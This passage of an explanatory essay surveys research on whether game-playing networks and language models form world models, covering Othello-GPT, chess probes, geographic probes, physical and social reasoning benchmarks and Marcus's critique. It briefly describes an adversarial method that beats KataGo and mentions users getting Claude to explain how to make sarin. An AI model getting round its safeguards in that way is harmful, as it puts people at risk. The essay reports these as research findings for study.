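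This seems to contradict the Othello experiments, in which editing the internal board changed the network's predictions in the expected way. The choice of layers explains much of the conflict. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, where the network has nearly finished computing its move, while the Othello researchers also edited earlier layers, before the network had used the board. A board representation could guide the choice of move in the middle layers and still be present in the last layer, where it no longer affects the move. Settling the question for chess would require editing the middle layers of these same models.

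The two groups also set different standards. The Othello edits worked on average, with about 0.1 errors per position, while soundness allows no errors. A network can use its board most of the time and still fail under attack. The detour tests also don't prove that the random-play copy of Othello-GPT is sound. They used the network's lowest-ranked legal moves, a kind of attack that Balogh and Jelasity found was usually about as weak as random play against their chess models.

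Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found some direct evidence of imperfections in Othello-GPT. In *From States to Dynamics*, they measured how much probability the random-play copy gives to illegal moves. This probability is small early in the game but reaches about 7% by the 58th move. The earlier error rate of 0.01% counted only the network's top prediction, so it missed these lower-ranked mistakes. Linear probes on the network's representations could also distinguish legal from illegal moves, and playing on an occupied square from failing to trap a disc or moving out of turn. Cao and colleagues didn't edit the representations, so their results don't show whether the network uses this information to avoid illegal moves.

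Jennifer Lin and colleagues offer an account that fits most of these findings in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. On their reading, the network flips discs using many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares and patterns, rather than a general procedure. One rule might update three squares in a row when a certain move traps the discs on them, and another might do the same elsewhere on the board. According to Cao and colleagues, this work describes a neuron that responds to a trapping move and changes the network's representation of the board so that the trapped discs flip.

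A bag of such rules would produce a representation of the board that probes can read and that affects the network's moves. The representation would be wrong wherever the rules conflict or leave a gap, and an adversary searching for such positions would find them. So "world model" and "bag of heuristics" can both describe the same network, since the first refers to what it represents and the second to how it computes that representation. Random games would fill more of the gaps than expert games because they reach more kinds of position. This fits the Othello results, but it fits the chess results less well, because the chess models trained on random games were easier to attack from familiar openings.

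### Beating superhuman Go programs

Weaknesses of this kind also occur outside small research models. KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary isn't a good Go player, but it wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it's too late to save the stones. Human experts have learned the method and used it to beat Go programs without a computer's help.

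KataGo receives the full board at every move and has the rules built in, so it can't lose track of the position the way a chess model might. Its weakness is in judging which groups of stones are safe. Self-play made it excellent at judging the positions that strong players reach but poor at judging a type they almost never reach. In a 2024 follow-up, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for this weakness, including further training against such attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three.

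### What do games show about text?

Two of the studies above also tested large language models. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a full answer, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time. Their 2025 study gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and a few values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. The models' estimates of the missing values were mostly poor, although their training data include plenty of physics. Both experiments were small and used models that have since been replaced, but the results suggest that a model can have read the correct law and still not apply it when the problem doesn't mention it.

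In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (*The Gradient*, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel doubts that we can learn much about text from the Othello results. He argues that Othello is entirely symbolic. Two people can play a complete game with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor or wash dishes that way. In his view, a network that recovers a board from a list of moves has gone from one set of symbols to another, which gives no reason to expect that predicting text will produce a model of the physical world.

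A defender of the Othello work can accept most of this. Li and colleagues' experiment proves that learning to predict can produce state tracking, since one clear case is enough to show that something is possible. It isn't evidence that every kind of state can be recovered from every kind of sequence.

The remaining disagreement is about how much of a situation can be inferred from text that describes it. A list of Othello moves determines the colour of every square. From the sentence "she dried the plates and put them away", we can infer that the plates are no longer wet, but not how heavy they are, how firmly she held them or which cupboard they went into. A network might recover facts like the plates being dry as reliably as Othello-GPT recovers its board, but recover facts like their weight only as far as other sentences supply them.

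## Why would predicting text require knowledge of the world?

The next move in a random game of Othello depends only on the rules and the board, but the next word of a news report may depend on an election, a flood or a football score. Many AI researchers think this is why networks trained on text learn about so many subjects. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People write text while describing a world and acting in it.
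2. Facts about that world affect which words they write next.
3. A network that captures those facts can predict the words better, which lowers its loss (its average penalty on the tokens that actually occur).
4. Training adjusts the network's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.

If these premises hold, training on text should push a network towards capturing facts about the world, although nobody programmed it to learn any.

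Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a well-known version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". That reality includes the people who write the text, so he thought a good predictor could work out that they have thoughts, feelings and ideas. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) credits Sutskever with a shorter version, in which text is the shadow of the processes that caused it and learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

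*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a medical example. A hospital report describes a patient who became confused and started trembling, then continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The next word is probably "elevated" or "normal". Both fit the grammar and style of a medical report, so the right choice depends on the patient's ammonia level. The doctor only had to write down the laboratory result, but the network has to guess it from the symptoms.

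If the network rates "elevated" as most likely and the next word turns out to be "normal", training adjusts its weights slightly to make "normal" more likely in that context. Over many thousands of reports, these adjustments should give the network some knowledge of which symptoms go with which results.

### How much is a fact worth?

A formula from information theory makes the third premise more exact. Let p(x) be the actual probability that token x comes next after a given text, and q(x) the probability the network gives it. The network's average penalty is the cross-entropy:

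H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Logarithms to base 2 express the penalty in bits, so a token the network gave a probability of 50% has a penalty of 1 bit. H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. D(p‖q) is the divergence between the data and the model. It is zero if the network's probabilities match the real ones and positive otherwise. Training can lower only the divergence, and learning a relevant fact is one way to do that.

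Suppose that in certain passages a fact about the world makes one word 95% likely and another 5% likely. A network that hasn't learned the fact gives each word 50%. Its average penalty is 1 bit, which consists of about 0.29 bits of entropy and 0.71 bits of divergence. A network that has learned the fact gives the likelier word 95%. This prediction is calibrated, meaning that the word comes next 95% of the time, so the divergence disappears and the average penalty falls by about 0.71 bits.

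The saving is an average. The network that has learned the fact needs about 0.93 fewer bits than the one that hasn't when the likelier word comes next, and about 3.32 more when the other word does. The fact is still worth learning because the second case is rare.

How much a fact saves over the whole of training depends on how often it matters. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, the totals would be:

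| How often the fact matters | Number of times | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million tokens | 1,000,000 | about 714,000 bits |
| Once in a billion tokens | 10,000 | about 7,140 bits |
| Once in a trillion tokens | 10 | about 7 bits |

A network has a limited number of weights in which to store what it learns, and a fact that saves 7 bits may take more than 7 bits to store. Just specifying one person out of a million takes about 20 bits. So we should expect a network to learn the birthplace of a famous composer, but not the birthplace of a village organist mentioned in only ten documents.

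General facts help a model predict more text than particular ones do. Knowing that liver disease can raise ammonia levels helps with a great many medical reports, while knowing one patient's result helps only with texts about that patient. A fact doesn't improve prediction if no text depends on it, however important it is in life, and people often don't write down what is obvious.

We can learn little about a network's knowledge from its average loss. Even the fact worth 714,000 bits lowers the average by less than a ten-millionth of a bit per token. A network could lack thousands of such facts and still have almost the same loss as one that knew them all.

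### The limit in Othello

Few facts help a network predict moves in random Othello. Once it knows the rules, the board and whose turn it is, it can work out every legal move. If there are ten, and the program that generates the games picks one at random, the best possible prediction gives each move 10%. The penalty is then log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. All of it is entropy, so no other fact, such as one about strategy or the players, could lower it.

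The state the network has to track is also small, taking about as much computer memory as a 13-letter word. Each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white, so the board needs at most 64 × log₂ 3, or about 101 bits, plus one more for the side to move.

The limit is lower for expert games, because a network can also benefit from learning which moves strong players prefer. There is no comparable list of everything that could help a network predict text. A network that has learned grammar can still improve by learning some chemistry, and then by learning which chemists disliked each other. Because nobody knows the entropy of text, we can't say how much further a network could improve.

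### Truth, error and fiction

The formula contains no term for truth. It measures how well the network predicts what people write, which includes their mistakes, lies and novels.

A network that predicts text saves a lot of bits by learning that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, because many texts mention this address. Most real Victorian Londoners' addresses appear in hardly any texts, so learning them would save almost nothing. Similarly, if most writers who mention the Great Wall of China and space claim that the wall is visible from there, a network lowers its loss by predicting that claim, even though it is false.

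Yudkowsky's partial answer is that predicting an error is different from making one. Someone who can predict your mistakes could play you on stage, mistakes included, without being prone to them herself. A network that predicts both an astronaut's memoir and a book of popular myths may do best by representing what is true as well as what various people believe.

The prediction argument therefore gives a reason to expect a network to have knowledge of the truth where the truth affects what people write, as in laboratory reports and football results. Where writers all share a false belief, it only gives a reason to expect knowledge of that belief. It also doesn't guarantee that a network that represents the truth will output it, because the most likely continuation of a conspiracy theorist's blog post is more of the conspiracy theory.

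### Shortcuts

A network may also reach a low loss without the knowledge that seems necessary. In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan describes trying to learn poker from the results of his games. He picked up decent rules of thumb for betting but no theory of the game. He thinks language models likewise seem to understand, but behave like systems that have fitted their data too closely.

The taxi network that learned an impossible map of Manhattan shows that this can happen. It almost always chose a legal next turn, so correcting the map would have reduced its loss very little. The same can happen with text. A network can complete "she dropped the glass and it" with "shattered" because the words "dropped", "glass" and "shattered" often occur together. This association fails if she dropped the glass onto a pillow, but the failure raises the loss noticeably only if people write about soft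 landings fairly often.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* argues against the simplest form of this objection. N-gram systems, which long predate modern language models, choose the next word by counting which words have followed the last two or three. When trained on Jane Austen, they produce sentences that start well but soon become incoherent. Today's models write far better, so they must be doing more than counting which words follow which.

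A network's method of predicting text could therefore fall anywhere between counting word pairs and understanding medicine. For example, it could combine thousands of narrow rules that each work in some circumstances, as Othello-GPT seems to do. The variety of text makes any one shortcut less reliable, since a rule that works in recipes may fail in court judgments. But we need experiments on what a network has learned, not just the formula, to determine whether it has replaced its shortcuts with something more general.

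### Predictions out of reach

Some facts that would help a network predict text may be too hard for it to work out. Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can produce the entry "8,633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A network that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. For products hundreds of digits long, no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

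The product determines the primes, so a perfect predictor would in principle have no loss on them, but actual networks will go on guessing. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, which the researchers could write only after doing the experiment. A network also has a fixed number of processing steps to predict each token, even if the author spent days choosing the words.

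Yudkowsky introduced these examples to show that a network trained on human writing isn't necessarily limited to human ability. He went further and called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that people don't perform the task of being human perfectly, so that task isn't capped at human ability either. Yudkowsky's defenders read him as saying only that abilities beyond the human level would still improve text prediction. One of them added that the same is true of practically any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi.

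Another critic accused Yudkowsky of moving between two claims. Yudkowsky's examples concern the task on which developers train the network, but his title makes a claim about what the trained network is. The argument about world knowledge has the same gap, since a task can reward knowledge of chemistry without a particular network acquiring it. The network may be too small, the relevant texts too few, or the training process unable to find the solution. Sutskever's claim was about predicting the next token *well*, and he didn't specify in that argument how well a network must predict before it needs a given piece of knowledge.

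### Learning from the world or from people

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the argument by comparing language models with the brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what the senses will detect next and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. If the theory is right, learning by prediction does not prevent a system from having a world model, because people get theirs the same way.

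The comparison leaves out that a brain predicts sights and sounds, while a text-only model predicts what people have written. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) that this difference may explain most of the models' success. He suggests that the models copy what human minds do, using the writing those minds produced, without learning about the world the way people do. He compares this to a very indirect way of scanning human brains. If he is right, the fact that a simple training method gives language models some of the mind's abilities doesn't show that the mind learns by a similar method.

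The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things on the wall. An earlier post, *The Cave Allegory Revisited*, puts GPT in a deeper cave, where it can't see the shadows and only hears the prisoners talk about them.

A child might learn that a boiling kettle can burn her by seeing steam, hearing the water rumble and once touching the metal. Years later she writes, "Careful, it's only just boiled." A network trained on her sentence gets the conclusion without the experiences behind it, and it can repeat the warning even if it lacks her ability to learn from experience.

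Levine uses this idea to explain why models trained to predict video have been less successful than language models. People have already divided the world into categories such as kettles, promises and diseases, and text-trained models can copy those categories, while a video model has to find them itself. The formula for the loss suggests another possible reason. Much of the unpredictability in a video lies in details such as the exact movement of leaves, so a network may lower its loss more by predicting that movement better than by learning what a promise is. Both explanations fit the results, and Levine's comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

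Levine's account is also compatible with much of the prediction argument. A network that copies how doctors reason about ammonia has to represent something about ammonia, and Sutskever expected networks to learn about the world partly by modelling the people who write about it. The two men differ more over what a network could do when there is no human knowledge to copy. Sutskever suggested that it could predict what an imaginary person with far greater insight would do. There is less reason to expect this to work if the network has only a crude copy of human thought, as Levine suspects.

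Copied knowledge may still be useful outside text. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine said that robots can now draw on language models, including ones that also process images, for common sense. Such a model can guess what will happen if a robot walks past a slippery-floor sign, so the robot doesn't have to fall to find out. Levine described these answers as reasonable guesses rather than expert behaviour.

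### A theorem about agents

The prediction argument gives a reason to expect a network to have a world model but doesn't prove that it must. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does give a proof, but it applies to agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals.

The environment has a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and a world model is any sufficiently accurate estimate of these probabilities. A goal can have several steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the largest number of steps in any alternative.

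The theorem assumes an agent that does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to depth n. More exactly, its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

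For an outcome with a probability of 50% and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate models.

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. Researchers tell the robot to try the door 100 times, and its first action must be to bet on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times, for example by pressing one of two buttons. It succeeds if the bet is right. A competent robot will bet on "more than r" when r is 50 and on "at most r" when r is 90. By gradually raising r, the researchers can find where the robot changes its bet. This will be close to 70, so they learn how often the door opens without examining the robot's insides. A less competent robot may switch a little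 early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

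They also proved that the result doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. If a blue button opens a door more often than a red one, such an agent only has to press blue. It would press blue whether the two buttons worked 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its behaviour.

### Does the theorem apply to language models?

A language model that has only been pretrained doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it is trained to predict tokens, not to achieve a wide range of goals. AlphaZero doesn't clearly meet them either, since it is trained only to win. Even for agents with many goals, the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false in the real world because some changes, such as a plate breaking, can't be undone. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that an agent's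 choices encode a model. It doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows.

Predicting one token at a time can still require a world model. A predictor's loss depends on the exact probabilities it gives, whereas the button-pressing agent only has to pick the better option. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds that looking ahead can improve an immediate prediction. For instance, working out what a chess move would lead to helps predict whether a player will make it. Training also adjusts how the model processes earlier tokens so that this processing helps with later ones.

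Another obstacle is that Richens and colleagues assume an agent that can observe the full state of its environment, while a language model receives only text. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The extended theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can wander at random until it happens to satisfy the goal, but it still has to place the right bet at the start, which requires knowing the real probabilities.

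This result depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states, such as whether the door really opened. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A language model's loss is like such a goal because it depends only on tokens. The patient's ammonia level affects the loss through the word the doctor wrote, and if the doctor misread the result, the network does best by predicting the misreading. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the hidden world an agent must know when its goals refer only to observations.

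## What do text-trained models know about the physical and social world?

Writers seldom mention a city's latitude, but they often mention things that depend on it, such as the city's weather, neighbours and languages. If the prediction argument is right, a network trained on such text should learn something about where places are. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested this by trying to extract a map of the world from language models.

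### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark studied the Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion weights, and the smaller Pythia models. Both families learned from text alone. The researchers ran thousands of names through each model and saved the representation of each name's last token. They then trained linear probes to calculate a location or a date from that representation, and tested the probes on names they had held back. The largest Llama-2 model gave these results, where an r² of 1 is perfect:

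| Names | Number | Probe predicts | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

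Larger models did better, and nonlinear probes were hardly more accurate than linear ones. The New York score is low, probably because few people write about individual schools and bridges.

The researchers also found a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model unfinished sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and fixing the neuron at different values changed which decade the model predicted. So at least some of this information affects the output.

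### Does the probe draw the map?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. Suppose a model represents only which country a place is in, such as "in Peru" or "in Japan". The probe could learn Peru's coordinates during training and then put every Peruvian town in the middle of Peru. The resulting map would look good, but its geography would have come from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

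To test this, they trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing scores 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert, but added that labels for larger regions could produce the same result.

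Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well a place's country alone predicts its latitude and longitude. He gave a simple predictor each place's true country, and it guessed the average position of places in that country. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 models. A high score therefore doesn't require knowing where places are within a country.

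He also ran the probes on static word vectors, which record which words occur near each other and stay the same in every context. One set, GloVe, has a vector for each word, so he averaged the words in a name. Another, Wikipedia2Vec, has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so it separates places that share a name. On the names that all of them cover, they compare as follows:

| Representation | r², latitude / longitude | Median error | r², year of death |
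|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Some of the associations behind these scores have little to do with geography. The vectors of eastern place names are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western place names are closer to American universities. The comparison favors Wikipedia2Vec, because Barenholtz specified which place each name meant for that model, while Llama-2 had to infer it.

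Most of Llama-2's advantage over the averaged word vectors came from putting places in the right country. Its predictions ordered places within a country poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, the probes did worse than guessing the average position, whichever representation they used. But that test is severe, because a probe with no examples from the Americas has to extrapolate across an ocean and might fail even if the model had a good map.

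Another of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to Llama-2. When he removed the country information from its representations and trained a new probe on what was left, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. So the model does seem to have some information about the layout within countries, which the original probe mostly missed because nearly all the variation in the data is between countries.

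Editing the representations doesn't settle the matter either. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited two smaller models' representations of city names so that a probe would read more accurate coordinates from them. The models then predicted each city's country better, and edits that made the coordinates less accurate made the predictions worse. The location information therefore helps cause the output. But the test was to name a country, so the edits could have worked by strengthening or weakening a country label.

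### How word statistics can contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why this information is in the word statistics at all. Their starting assumption is that how often two words occur together depends on the distance between the things they name:

P<sub>ij</sub> = P<sub>i</sub> P<sub>j</sub> C(d<sub>ij</sub>)

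Here P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> are the frequencies of the two words, P<sub>ij</sub> is how often they occur near each other, and d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance in space or time between the things they name. The function C usually falls as that distance grows. For example, writers mention April with May more often than with October, and the same pattern holds around the year.

Imagine a table with a row and a column for each month, showing how strongly each pair is associated. Under this assumption, each row is the row above it shifted along by one month. The main patterns in any table like this are sine and cosine waves, and word-vector methods work by storing the strongest patterns. Month number m therefore gets two coordinates proportional to

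cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12),

which place the twelve months around a circle in calendar order. Years don't repeat, so they form a rippled curve instead, and a linear probe can combine its waves to calculate the year. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in simple word vectors and in large language models.

The circle of months remained even when researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. Many other words vary with the seasons, so "snow" can still link January with February.

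This makes "mere word statistics" and "a map" less distinct than they first appear. The statistics have the shape of a calendar because people write about a world with seasons. Barenholtz is still right that a probe's accuracy doesn't show that a model has done more than absorb those statistics. A map also isn't a full world model, because it doesn't represent how anything changes, and Gurnee and Tegmark call their result only a basic ingredient of one.

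### Pianos, bakeries and falling objects

Reasoning about a situation requires more than a store of locations. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, tested whether models could apply simple physical and social concepts. A typical item has two contexts and two conclusions:

- C₁: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- C₂: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
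- T₁: The piano is right of Ali.
- T₂: The piano is left of Ali.

A model gets full marks if it gives each conclusion a higher probability after the context that supports it:

P(T₁|C₁) > P(T₁|C₂) and P(T₂|C₂) > P(T₂|C₁)

A model can't pass by preferring a common sentence, because the same sentence is correct after one context and wrong after the other. A model that guesses scores 0.5.

The researchers tested 20 open models on 4,374 items. The best model scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people. Models did best on social interactions, such as whether someone who is being rude is respecting or insulting another person, averaging 0.86. They did worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62. The best model reached 0.75 on these items, while people scored 0.96. Word associations may explain part of the difference. "Rude" and "insulting" often appear together, which could help a model choose the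 right answer. "Left" and "right" are also associated, but the association is the same whichever way a person turns, so it doesn't help a model work out which side an object is on.

People also made mistakes. Many accepted, for example, that a bakery north of Chao would be south of him after he turned around. Unlike people, models did worse on longer items, and their scores could shift by up to 0.07 when the researchers changed only details such as names and objects. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores show what text-trained models did poorly on then and don't establish a limit on what they can learn.

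*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified a three-dimensional pattern inside models for relations such as "above" and "left of". When researchers shifted a model's representation in one of these directions and asked where an object was, the answers tended to shift the same way. This worked less well for "in front of", perhaps because that relation is spread over several tokens.

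*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports less impressive results. Its probes for spatial information reached an r² of only about 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing representations in the middle layers changed the models' answers, so the models were using the information, but the paper describes it as fragmented and dependent on the form of the task. A model may therefore work out where an object is in one kind of puzzle without having a general method for doing so.

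*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) reports that people also did better at practical geography than all 30 models tested on MapEval, a set of 700 questions about maps and places. None of the models got more than 67% right, and they found distances, directions and route planning particularly hard. Some of the questions involve images of maps, however, so the scores don't depend only on what models learn from text.

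### Working with new facts

Models can do better when the prompt states the relevant relations. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relations the text did not state. Models with more than about ten billion weights could generally infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. This still worked when the researchers replaced the names with random three-letter strings, so the models weren't relying on anything they had read about someone named Alice.

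The researchers then gave the model a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter, Eve, whose daughter is Fiona. They took the model's representation of "Eve" from this prompt and put it in Beth's place in the first. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If the representation had contained the fact "has mother Daisy", the model should have kept treating Daisy as Eve's mother. The models apparently represent a position in the family separately from the name of the person who fills it.

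Qin and colleagues found the same organisation in tasks about age order and biological interactions. The models mostly stored links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, without placing everyone on one map. This is enough to answer questions about three people, but it may be less dependable for a long story, where a question could require combining many links.

### Predicting what people will do

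One way to test a model's social knowledge is to ask it to predict the results of experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and compared the predicted effects of each treatment with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

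A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effect sizes are right. If a model predicted that every message would change opinions twice as much as it did, the correlation would still be perfect. Survey experiments also suit language models unusually well, since participants read text and answer questions about it. Success there may not carry over to predicting behavior in other settings, such as who will help a stranger on a train.

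Binz and colleagues built Centaur, presented in *Nature* in 2025, by further training a Llama model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the individual choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did, and it also predicted choices in some experiments unlike those in its training.

Because of that extra training, Centaur's success can't be credited to ordinary text alone. A model can also predict a choice without reproducing the process that led to it. In a multi-round gambling task, people often repeat a choice that has just paid off, so a model could predict their choices well from the earlier ones while making little use of the instructions. Centaur's success is evidence that human behaviour can be predicted from records of it, but it is weaker evidence about how people make choices or how the model predicts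 them.

### Beliefs and feelings

The dispute about whether models understand minds has centred on stories about false beliefs. In one that the psychologist Michal Kosinski used in 2023, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside. Language models correctly answered that she believes the bag contains chocolate, and Kosinski suggested that an ability to track beliefs might have emerged from language training.

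Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, then made the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but the model he tested still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. This suggested to Ullman that the earlier success had come from the familiar form of the story.

Ivanova and colleagues note that a model may also fail in this way because it misses what "transparent" implies about what someone can see, even if it can reason about beliefs. In that case, Ullman's test exposed a gap in physical knowledge. A fair test would check separately whether the model can recognize that people can see through a transparent bag. If it can but still gives the wrong belief, the problem is more likely how it reasons about minds.

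The two sides also differ over what counts as understanding. If understanding a belief means predicting what someone will say and do because of it, a model could show understanding by succeeding reliably across many altered stories. Those successes would not be enough if understanding also requires having beliefs oneself.

Similar caution applies to emotions. Researchers led by Nicholas Sofroniew found that they could identify a character's emotion from Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of stories that never named it. When Barenholtz tried the same method with static word vectors on similar stories, it picked the right emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of them, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A story about grief can mention a funeral without using the word "grief", so its vocabulary can still hint at the emotion. Sofroniew's group also reports that changing Claude's representations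 alters its behaviour, which the word-vector result can't explain.

### Marcus's case against world models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks language models have a basic defect that evidence of this kind doesn't reveal. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), he defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" representation of a set of things in some part of the world. A video game has one because its program records where each character is and what she is carrying. An ant has one too, because it tracks its position as it wanders and can then walk straight home. Marcus argues that nobody can point to where a language model stores everything about a person, or to the procedure that updates that information.

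This definition is stricter than the one in the theorem about agents, which requires only accurate probabilities for what happens next. Marcus doubts that such probabilities are enough for general intelligence.

His examples come from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the systems involved. Most are single errors, so they don't show how often a system failed even at the time. They also differ in how well they support his claim:

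| Marcus's example | How it bears on world models |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT moved a queen over a knight, and o3 tried to move a pinned pawn | Directly: both moves are illegal on the actual board |
| Grok 3 missed its opponent's three in a row at noughts and crosses played with other letters | Directly: the state was small and fully stated |
| ChatGPT called the American actor Harry Shearer British | Partly: it could be a failure to retrieve a fact the model had stored |
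| Claude, running a small shop, dropped its discount codes and then brought them back | Partly: it could be a failure to keep track of decisions or a poor business judgement |
| An image generator drew a puppy with five legs | Weakly for text: it concerns how a system makes pictures |
| Users got Claude to explain how to make sarin | Weakly: a system can know what sarin does and still break a rule |
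| Grok praised the health benefits of being hit by a bus | Hardly at all: the user had asked for a persuasive essay saying so |

Chess is the easiest of these to recheck, because a program can count illegal moves. A July 2026 blog post, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, rates language models as barely novice level on ChessBench, a test of how well they play. The accompanying summary of *ChessBench* (2026), written by the chatbot Claude, reports that Claude Opus chose a legal move 8% of the time, and 73% when given a list of them.

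According to the summary, the model fails to keep track of the board. That may be part of the problem, but copying a move from a list doesn't require tracking the board. The 27% of moves that were still illegal must have another cause, such as trouble with the notation or the instructions, and the same cause could account for some of the original failures. A chatbot's summary is also a weak source. It somewhat supports the view that chess remains a problem for language models, but it can't establish the size or cause of the problem.

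Chess networks trained only on games rarely make illegal moves in ordinary play, so learning by prediction doesn't prevent a system from following the rules. But adversaries could still force those networks into errors, and Marcus asks for reliability under unusual conditions.

Marcus also claims that Othello is the only solid case in which a generative AI system reliably maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity. Later work makes this harder to defend. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network trained on taxi routes that keeps a running estimate of its position and has an internal "compass" pointing towards its destination. When researchers turned the compass, the taxi followed the new direction. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Qin and colleagues' family experiments show something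 comparable in large language models, though only for a few people in a short prompt.

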